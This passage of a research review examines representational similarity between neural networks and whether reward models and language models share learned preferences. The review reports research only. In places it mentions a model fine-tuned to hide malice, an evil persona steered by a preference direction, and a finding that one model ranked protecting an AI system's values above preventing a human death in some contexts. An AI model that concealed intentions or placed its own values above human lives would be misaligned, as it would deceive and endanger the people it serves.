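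The researchers also define a distance between probabilities that does limit how different the representations can be. It compares log-probabilities, so it doesn't neglect unlikely labels. Its main term is the largest value, over the labels *y*, of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]},$$

where ψ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-probability of *y* relative to a fixed reference label. A matching term swaps the roles of inputs and labels. If the distance is at most ε and the representations have *M* dimensions, then their dissimilarity is at most 2*M*ε on the researchers' own scale from 0 to 1.

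This guarantee would be hard to use with a language model, because with 4,096 dimensions it rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.0001. The dissimilarity measure also uses the label vectors to compare representations, which removes the effect of stretching. Two models could therefore be identical on this measure and still have a low RSA score.

### The case for expecting agreement

Most of these results concern what is possible. Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that well-trained networks have much less freedom in practice, because a hard task has few solutions. The title refers to Cao and Yamins's 2024 idea that, for a network of a given size, the variety of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

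They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match apart from rescaling. Their first theorem applies to two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Under its conditions, at least *m*/*d* of the units in the earlier layer match, where *d* is the layer's width and *m* is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the layer must use to perform the task. For example, if a task requires the nonlinearity of at least 700 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 70 percent of the layer's units match.

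A common type of unit has a response that is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. For these units, the proof relies on the kink at the threshold. An invertible linear map can't smooth out a kink, so both networks must have kinks in the same places.

By a second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are strongly aligned at the layers before it. Exceptions exist, but randomly drawn weights would have zero probability of producing one.

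Neither theorem guarantees a high raw RSA score. Two networks can have the same kinds of unit but different numbers of copies of each, which changes the distances. In the example with three inputs, a hundred copies of the unit for *x*₂ would have the same effect as stretching it tenfold. Yamins and Nayebi show that a similarity matrix can be split into a core that reflects the task and a remainder due to copies and other surplus structure. The remainder can dominate the raw score and make equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. Yamins and Nayebi describe several ways to remove it, and the geometry of the core then follows the first theorem.

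The correction builds on 2026 work by Theiss, Braun, Saxe and Grant, and both groups find that networks without surplus structure have little freedom, while other networks can have a lot. It is still unclear how much surplus real networks have. Yamins and Nayebi argue that language models probably use much of their width, because larger models keep improving and so seem to use the extra units. This argument is plausible but indirect, and they say that measuring the surplus would take experiments such as removing units and retraining narrower networks.

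The second theorem also assumes that the final layers agree, and Nielsen and colleagues show that similar probabilities don't guarantee this. A version for approximate agreement allows the error to grow at each step back from the final layer, and it doesn't include a calculation of how fast the error grows in standard architectures.

In language models, the theory predicts matching units inside the components of each block, but only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total to which the components add their outputs. Researchers often take representations from the residual stream, so stretching can still lower the RSA score.

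The theory predicts that in well-trained networks, a fitted linear map should track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA does. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the study's many poorly performing networks with random filters, which their theory doesn't cover, but they haven't yet tested this explanation.

### When a low score is informative

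A low score is most informative when the networks had little freedom to represent the same function in different ways. If two linear networks both have minimum weight-norm solutions on the same inputs, the result from Braun and colleagues implies that any score below 1 comes from a difference in what they compute. Trained language models won't meet that condition exactly, but a researcher can estimate their freedom by repeating the training from a different random start. If two runs of the same procedure score 0.9 against each other and 0.1 against a network trained on other data, the change of data probably changed the dominant geometry. If the two runs score only 0.15 against each other, the 0.1 is close to what a different random start produces by itself.

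For reward models, repeating only the preference training takes less compute than training from scratch. But both runs then start from the same language model, so they will tend to score higher than fully independent runs would, and other low scores will look more significant by comparison than they are.

Fitting a linear map from each network to the other can help explain a low score. If both maps predict new items well, the networks differ mainly by stretching, and any linear readout from one has a close counterpart in the other. If only one map predicts well, the network that is harder to predict probably carries information that the other lacks. Braun and colleagues found this asymmetry in simulations, where least-squares solutions predicted minimum-norm ones well but the reverse predictions were poor.

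A low score is evidence against shared preferences in particular only if preferences make up a large part of the geometry. If a preference feature accounted for half of the variance in both networks, networks that share it would score at least 0.5 under the model with independent features, whatever the other features were. A score near zero would then be good evidence against the same preference, and also against an exact reversal, which produces the same distances. But the highest share reported for an evaluative direction is about 26 percent, and at that share the model guarantees a score of only 0.11 or more.

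## Do separately trained networks converge on the same representations?

As networks become more capable, their representations increasingly place the same items close together, at least in small sets of items. Researchers still dispute whether the overall geometries are converging too. Most of the evidence comes from images and ordinary sentences, so it concerns how networks represent the world rather than their learned preferences.

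### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are shadows of the same event, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text could recover the same structure.

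Huh and his co-authors prove a version of this for contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were drawn at random. In an idealised world, the best such learner arranges its representations so that

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c,$$

where *P*(*a* | *b*) is the probability of observing *a* near *b*, and *c* is a constant. If each event produces exactly one image and one text, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are equal for images and texts. The two learners then have identical distances between events, and their RSA score is 1. But the formula contains only how often things occur together. A network that chooses floods and one that avoids them could both have this representation.

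"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Better language models had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap with the vision models, and more detailed captions raised the overlap further.

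However, the overlap between language and vision networks reached only 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated networks on a set of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The first two causes don't rule out the stretched or padded solutions of Braun and colleagues, which perform every task equally well. Much of the argument therefore depends on the preference for simple solutions, which could rule them out.

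The hypothesis has limits that matter for values. Huh and colleagues note that an image can't easily convey a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that networks with different information can't converge completely. They also acknowledge that developers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

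### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues re-examined the hypothesis with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 image–text pairs. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, calibrated it, and measured how closely it followed the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
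|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The 0.85 in the last row means that the overlap between the networks' neighbours rises fairly consistently with capability. The overlap itself is much lower than 85 percent. The researchers also found no alignment after calibration when they used a form of CKA that depends mainly on distances between close items. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a full match of geometry would imply a match of neighbours.

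Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. CKA's chance baseline varies from layer to layer, and the threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest baseline of any pair. A larger model may have one layer with a very high effective dimension, which raises the threshold even if the best-matching pair doesn't include that layer. The correction can therefore grow faster than the score as models get larger.

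They tested this on four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size. Calibrating the best score reduced the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 in one family and from 0.68 to −0.85 in another, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in a third. When they chose the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibration did not change the sign of the correlation in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

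That conclusion seems right, although their evidence for a global trend is also fragile. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In one of the others, not clipping extreme activations changed the mid-depth correlation from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. The Aristotelian trend can therefore depend on preprocessing too.

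### Same neighbours, different distances

Under the Aristotelian hypothesis, a modest RSA score is compatible with strong agreement about neighbours. Two networks might both place a malaria cure next to a tuberculosis cure, and a yacht next to a sports car, but disagree about how far medicine is from luxury goods. RSA counts every pair of items equally, and with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, at most 2 percent of the pairs in one network are neighbours.

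When the RSA match is exact, meaning that two networks put all the distances between items in the same order, every item has the same nearest neighbours in both. Shi and colleagues use this to rank similarity measures by how strict they are. Matching the order of all distances, which RSA compares, is stricter than matching nearest neighbours but less strict than matching the distances themselves, which CKA uses.

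In principle, then, two networks could score below 1 on CKA and still have an RSA score of 1. Shi and his co-authors prove that this happens in an idealised case where two learners have different contrastive objectives and plenty of data. If the squared distance between two items is *D* in one learner, it is 2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2*t*)) in the other, where *t* is a constant. The second distance always rises with the first, but less and less steeply.

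Real vision and language networks don't show this pattern. When the researchers predicted one network's squared distances from the other's, replacing the best-fitting straight line with the best-fitting increasing curve explained a median of only 0.04 to 0.12 percent more of the mismatch. In these networks, ranking the distances is therefore unlikely to reveal much agreement that CKA missed.

Agreement about neighbours may also extend beyond small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest total length of links. The share of links that two networks had in common rose with capability, even after calibration. Both the agreement and the trend weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. The strictest test is too demanding to show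 much, because a 1 percent difference in length reduces a shared link's weight to almost zero. Shi and colleagues also found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, which makes them weaker evidence of global agreement.

The meaning of "neighbour" also changes with the number of items. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to captions about the same model of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared for each item grew in proportion to the set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share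 only broad categories, and that the increase in overlap with better language models levels off among recent ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of comparison, though a finer scale doesn't reduce agreement between every pair of models. When they enlarged their own set from 256 to 16,384 items, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starts hardly changed.

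### Agreement between language models

Wu and Khosla (2026) used RSA to compare 16 language models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. The models range from older ones, such as BERT and GPT-2, to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems now in use. The researchers averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each sentence. The average RSA score was about 0.53 on collections of 10,000 sentences from the web.

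They introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA to find out whether agreement differs between close and distant pairs. It ranks all the distances once, then gives each pair a weight *W*ᵢⱼ before correlating the ranks:

$$\text{NW-RSA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,u_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}u_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}v_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here *u* and *v* are the ranks in the two networks minus their weighted means. In the binary version, a pair has weight 1 if either item is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in either network, and 0 otherwise. The score was about 0.10 when each neighbourhood contained 0.5 percent of the sentences, and 0.31 when it contained 20 percent. With every pair included, the score equals the ordinary RSA score.

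However, the binary version has a much lower chance baseline for small neighbourhoods. If the two networks' distances are unrelated and ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, about half of the selected pairs have ranks near 0 in the first network and could have any rank in the second, and the other half are the reverse. The mean rank in each network is then 1/4, the covariance is −1/16, and the variance is 5/48, so the correlation is −0.6. Measured from that baseline, a score of 0.10 is 44 percent of the way to a perfect match, compared with 53 percent for ordinary RSA.

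The graded version multiplies one weight from each network, and each weight shrinks smoothly with distance, so selecting pairs doesn't create a negative correlation. This version also showed weaker agreement among nearby sentences, which supports Wu and Khosla's conclusion even though the binary scores exaggerate the difference. The result doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who measured how agreement changes with capability, not whether it is higher for close or distant pairs.

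Counterfactual RSA tests which properties of the sentences the agreement between two networks depends on. In network A, researchers measure the distances between the original sentences. In network B, they measure the distance from each original sentence to an altered version of every other sentence, then correlate these distances with A's. If the score is much lower than the ordinary RSA score for the same sentences, the agreement depends on the altered property.

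Changing negation had by far the largest effect of the tested changes to sentence structure and logic. Replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", and making similar changes throughout, reduced the RSA score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom (for example, changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president") had hardly any effect, and neither did reversing the order of two sentences. In a separate test, giving one network paraphrases reduced the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words reduced it to 0.22.

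Wu and Khosla infer that, where a change had little effect, agreement comes largely from shared words. But the networks may also represent who did what along a low-variance direction, which barely affects RSA scores. A network could place "The guard attacked the prisoner" and "The prisoner attacked the guard" at nearly the same point and still strongly prefer one outcome to the other.

Some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning. When both networks received lists of invented words with no sentence structure, RSA was 0.31. It was 0.34 for invented words in grammatical sentences, 0.38 for lists of real words, and about 0.48 for sentences with only one invented word. The agreement also extends beyond broad topics. Within groups of sentences that all meant the same thing, RSA averaged 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 for sentences drawn from different groups.

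### Noise and the amount of data

The quality and quantity of training data can also determine how similar two networks become. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy data sets generated by the same rule. They measured alignment by estimating how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which items are close to it in the other. This measure is different from both RSA and CKA.

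For a two-layer linear network with one output, they derive the alignment exactly, assuming small starting weights and training inputs that vary along the same directions in both data sets. The hidden layer then effectively has a single direction, so everything depends on the correlation ρ between the directions the two networks learn. Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let α be the number of training examples per input dimension. Then

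$$\rho = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(\alpha-1)}, & \alpha>1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(1-\alpha)}, & \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

Because the distances depend on only one direction, the expected Pearson score for RSA on squared distances is ρ². The last column of the table uses this relation, which comes from the earlier result on utilities, not from the paper.

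| Examples per input dimension | ρ at SNR 1 | ρ at SNR 5 | Expected RSA at SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Cleaner data makes the networks more alike, but more data doesn't always. Alignment falls to zero when there is one example per input dimension, because the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. Small nonlinear networks and image classifiers trained with some random labels also had the lowest alignment near this point, although it didn't fall to zero in the nonlinear networks.

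When examples were scarce, networks trained on cleaner data had more similar representations but made larger errors on new examples. The link between capability and similarity in large models may therefore depend partly on their training data. People often disagree when they compare responses. If the pattern carries over to reward models, that noise would make separately trained ones learn less similar features from the comparisons, but Umar and Laio did not test this.

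### From shared concepts to human values

Some alignment researchers hope that convergence will make human values easier to find inside AI systems. This hope is based on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of learners, including humans and AI systems, will form roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything at a distance. Any system that needs to predict those effects has a reason to learn these concepts. If an AI system shared our concept of a person, developers might be able to locate that concept and use it to specify what the system should protect.

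Wentworth distinguishes the things humans care about from human values themselves. People and forests may be natural concepts that almost any capable system would learn, but "what humans value" may not be, because human values combine and weigh such things in ways that may be particular to us. Even a system with an accurate concept of human values need not share them, just as a con artist can understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it.

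Similar designs and training data could also explain the evidence for convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that randomly initialised models are more similar to each other than trained ones are. Among trained models, similarity is strongest on problems they fail to solve and in the layers before they settle on an answer. The paper concludes that the convergence left after training reflects shared architecture and data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

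Trained networks could still share more than their architecture supplies, despite the random baseline, because training could replace one common geometry with another that reflects the world. Architecture is also a less convincing explanation for agreement between vision and language models, because images and captions share little surface structure. Shared data is harder to rule out, since both kinds of model learn from what people choose to photograph and write about. A stronger test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would compare networks trained on data that people did not select in the same way.

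Agreement on ordinary items may also not be enough once a system starts optimising. Suppose an AI system's concept of human well-being matches ours on 9,999 of 10,000 outcomes, but it rates the one exception highest. That outcome is involved in only 0.02 percent of the pairwise distances, so it would barely affect an RSA score. A system that searches for the highest-rated outcome would choose it every time. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find such exceptions, including ones that no test set contains.

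## What has been found about preferences shared across networks?

A limited search found no study that computes RSA or CKA between the activations of networks trained on different preference data. The nearest studies compare other things, such as similarity judgements, reward model scores, or choices between outcomes. One study computes CKA between language models, but it uses encyclopaedia text and then looks at how the models behave together.

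### Do human-like similarities make human values easier to learn?

An AI system that groups actions the way people do should need less feedback to learn which ones people approve of. A penalty for stealing sweets, for example, would also discourage it from stealing money. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were, pair by pair, and another 200 rate each action from 0 to 100 on one of ten values.

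They also made a similarity matrix of the 50 actions for each of 20 language models. For 16 of the models, they used distances between representations. For the other four, all versions of GPT, they asked the model to rate each pair, so those matrices are based on stated judgements rather than activations. They measured each model's alignment as the RSA score between its matrix and the human one. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

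Each matrix then went to a simple learning agent, which had no other information about the actions. The agent faced a bandit task, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for its pick. In each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating. The agent learned on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. In the idealised version that Wynn and colleagues analyse, its predicted ratings for new actions are

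$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

where **y** holds the ratings it has seen, *K* the similarities among the actions it has tried, and *K*\* the similarities between tried and new actions.

The table shows how strongly a model's alignment correlated with the agent's performance. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

| Value | Mean reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Mean reward on new actions |
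|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Agents with more human-like matrices chose better among new actions for every value except difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. The correlations were higher when the researchers measured alignment only on pairs of one tried and one new action, reaching 0.77 for morality and integrity. This fits the formula, which uses those pairs to extend the ratings to new actions.

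The evidence is weaker for safe exploration, which means learning without doing much harm. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned agents took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the same agents took far fewer very bad actions.

The study reports *p*-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 could not be that significant, so the tests must have counted repeated runs of a model as separate cases. All runs of a model share one alignment score, so the smaller correlations are less certain than they look.

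In a control experiment, the best matrix depended on what the agent had to learn. When the reward was the length of each description, the agent earned more during learning with a matrix based on lengths than with the human matrix (80 against 70). When the reward was morality, it earned 80 with the human matrix and 44 with the length matrix, and took 38 and 594 bad actions respectively in 1,000 steps. On new actions, the length matrix lost its advantage even for length, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to how they split the actions.

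The formula also shows that the matrix has little influence on which values the agent learns, because the predictions are proportional to the ratings. If we measured the ratings from their midpoint and flipped every sign, an agent with the same matrix would learn the opposite values just as quickly. Human-like similarities therefore make a system easier to teach, whatever values it is taught.

In a smaller experiment on values that models already express, Wynn and colleagues asked nine language models to rate the morality of actions. Models with more human-like similarity judgements gave ratings slightly closer to people's. The correlation between this alignment and the squared difference between model and human ratings was −0.149, so alignment explained about 2 percent of the variation in that difference. In their simulations, alignment and reward had correlations of 0.65 to 0.75, but the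 researchers had built the similarity matrix from the morality scores themselves, so it reflected only preferences.

### The same goal with different representations

Two networks can perform equally well at the same task but organise their activations around different things. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) shows this with two standard methods of deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks by trial and error. DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest prediction, while PPO mainly adjusts the probability of each action directly.

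The researchers trained one network with each method to find a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. Both networks solved the maze, and they had the same architecture up to the readout and received the same images. Within each network, the researchers then computed the cosine similarity between the activations for every pair of locations.

DQN gave similar representations to locations that are equivalent under the maze's symmetries, such as mirror-image positions at the same distance from the goal. PPO gave similar representations to locations where the best move is the same. This fits what each method has to learn. DQN estimates expected reward, which is the same at equivalent locations, while a network that only has to choose a move can ignore the distance to the goal.

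Halvagal and colleagues don't report an RSA score between the two networks, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Of all pairs of locations, 2.4 percent are equivalent by symmetry and 30 percent share a best move, and 62 percent of the equivalent pairs also share a best move. Suppose the first network had only two distances, a short one for equivalent pairs and a long one for all others, and the second did the same for pairs that share a best move. The correlation between their matrices would be

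$$\frac{0.62\times0.024 - 0.024\times0.30}{\sqrt{0.024\times0.976\times0.30\times0.70}} \approx 0.11.$$

The real networks would probably score higher, since both also preserve some structure from the images. Still, two networks trained on the same rewards and able to reach the same goal could score low, and nobody designed these networks to score low.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, which could explain why their representations differ. To check this, the researchers trained a network with SARSA, which predicts rewards like DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller maze, its representations followed the maze's symmetries, as DQN's did. The same broad pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong, where the researchers used mirror-image situations to approximate exact symmetry.

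Developers often use PPO or a related method to train a language model on a reward model's scores. If the maze results carry over, the two models could represent responses quite differently even if the language model learned exactly the reward model's preferences. Halvagal and colleagues did not test this.

### Reward models with the same data and different base models

The closest study to an RSA of preference-trained networks compares reward models' outputs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* measured the distance between each pair of ten leading reward models by how differently they ranked the same one-word answers, so the items in the dissimilarity matrix are the reward models themselves. The researchers then tested whether distances were smaller between models that shared a base model, developer or size.

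All three factors were associated with the distances. The base model, the language model from which developers build a reward model, accounted for 27 percent of the variation. The reported *p*-values come from simple regressions that treat the 45 distances between the ten models as independent, so the significance is probably overstated.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then asked what reward models built on different base models value. They put 54 questions to ten reward models, half about good things ("What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about bad things. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists classify as expressing agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or communion, such as "love" and "family".

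Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as one would expect if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with the words. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The Llama-based models favor agency more than the Gemma-based models do, but they don't prefer it to communion outright. Their ten highest-ranked answers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. A direct correlation of all their scores might therefore still be fairly high.

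Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the best response to a reward *r* is to reweight the base model's probabilities by *e*^(β*r*), where β is a constant. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward that would turn one into the other:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

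where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities they give to answer *y* to question *x*, and *c*(*x*) doesn't depend on the answer. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers multiplied the difference in log-probabilities by the average of the two probabilities. Going from Gemma to Llama on the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest value of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest.

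The training experiments provide the strongest evidence that the base model is responsible for the gap between the reward models. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and training settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first third of training, as the Gemma model came to rate agency words more highly and the Llama model did the same for communion words, and then stayed roughly constant.

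They also varied the source and amount of data. A second, non-overlapping data set gave similar results, but the amount of data mattered more. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the second set, more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset it. Even at that size, an exploratory comparison found that models built on Qwen still differed from both. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

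In the experiment with ten readouts on one frozen network, the readouts learned different rewards despite sharing a base and training data. Christian and colleagues show that using a different base adds a systematic difference, whose direction is predictable before preference training starts. However, they compared only scores, and they say that explaining how values pass from a base model to a reward model would require looking inside the models. RSA could show whether the geometry of these models also follows the base model more closely than the preference data.

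### Shared preference directions and opposite preferences

Networks may represent their preferences in similar ways even when they prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues found evidence of this within a single network, Gemma-3-27B. They had it choose between tasks as its default assistant and as six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. They then used the preference direction fitted to the assistant's utilities to predict each persona's utilities from the network's activations in that role.

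The assistant's direction predicted the utilities of all six personas better than the assistant's own utilities did, which would not be expected if the direction tracked only what the assistant likes. The evil persona's utilities had a weak negative correlation with the assistant's, but the assistant's direction predicted them with a correlation of 0.243. The researchers repeated the test with a direction fitted to each persona in turn, and in all 42 combinations the direction's predictions did better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

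The transfer is only partial. When researchers applied a direction fitted to one non-assistant persona to the activations of another, the predictions correlated on average 0.43 with the second persona's utilities and 0.67 with the first's. The direction therefore still reflects much of what the first persona likes.

The steering test gives causal evidence for the shared part. The researchers again steered Gemma's choices with the assistant's direction, this time while the network played each of the other personas. Averaged over the six personas, steering moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 5 and 95 percent. It even made the evil persona choose harmless tasks. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction appeared to make the evil persona more evil, which suggests that the direction represents something like "good by the current persona's standards" rather than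 a fixed set of values.

All of these personas share the same weights, so this is evidence about one network. Two other experiments compared networks with different weights, but each pair came from the same original model. The table gives the most relevant results.

| Direction fitted to | Utilities predicted | Correlation between the two sets of utilities | Correlation of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
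| Gemma-3-27B assistant | Same network with an evil prompt | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B assistant | Version fine-tuned to hide malice | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B assistant | Version fine-tuned to be sadistic | Not reported | −0.10 |
| Sadistic Qwen-3.5-122B | Qwen-3.5-122B assistant | Not reported | 0.05 |

The Llama experiment used eleven versions fine-tuned to have different characters, such as sarcastic or loving. For every version, the assistant's direction gave a higher correlation than the one between utilities, though the researchers chose the best of five layers for each. In the Qwen experiment, the direction hardly transferred, although each direction worked well in its own network, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71.

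It is unclear why the two experiments disagree. The Qwen model is much larger, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas may be more separate in larger models. They also failed to steer the original Qwen model with the methods that worked on Gemma. Since even fine-tuning one model can stop the direction from transferring, there is little reason to assume that separately trained models share a direction.

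### Do utilities converge as models grow?

Mazeika and colleagues made the broadest claim of shared preferences in a 2025 paper on "utility engineering". They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, then fitted utilities to the choices. Larger models chose more coherently, and their utilities converged across model families. The results held when the team translated or rephrased the questions, or put unrelated text before them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarises the claim and tests part of it.

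This is convergence in choices, and it doesn't show whether the models represent the outcomes alike. How much they converge also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Trhlik and colleagues note that models agree on broad orderings, such as saving a life over receiving money and receiving money over owing it. Suppose two models sort 50 outcomes into the same six blocks of roughly equal size, from worst to best, but order the outcomes within each block at random. Their rankings will still correlate at about 1 − 1/6², or 0.97. Two models could therefore have a correlation that high and still disagree completely about which lives to save first.

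Christian and colleagues compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using questions about the greatest thing ever. In every combination, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The researchers' measure gives more weight to likely words, so the gap may have grown partly because larger models were more confident. This result is compatible with growing agreement between models if they increasingly agree on the broad ordering of outcomes but still differ in what they value most.

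Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it chooses as part of a task. They gave five models 50 outcomes in six categories and asked them to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The overall ranking barely changed, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Still, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The changes were often larger within a category. For outcomes about saving human lives, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across models and fell to 0.42 in Qwen3-30B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, and in none when it had no task.

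The strength of a preference also depended on the context. Utilities imply exchange rates, such as the amount of money with the same utility as one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

These shifts don't seem to be random noise. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly changed the rankings in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rephrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the output. In some contexts, all five models also shifted in the same direction. For example, they ranked poorer countries relatively higher in video scripts than with no task. So models may share some of the ways context changes a ranking, as well as the ranking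 itself.

The researchers leave open whether a context changes what the model prefers or only its guess about what a reader expects. Either way, comparing two networks' utilities requires using the same context for both, since even a model and its exact copy could have different utilities in different contexts. Ideally, the comparison would cover several contexts, because two networks could have similar utilities when asked directly but different ones when writing an essay.

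### Similarity between models that play games together

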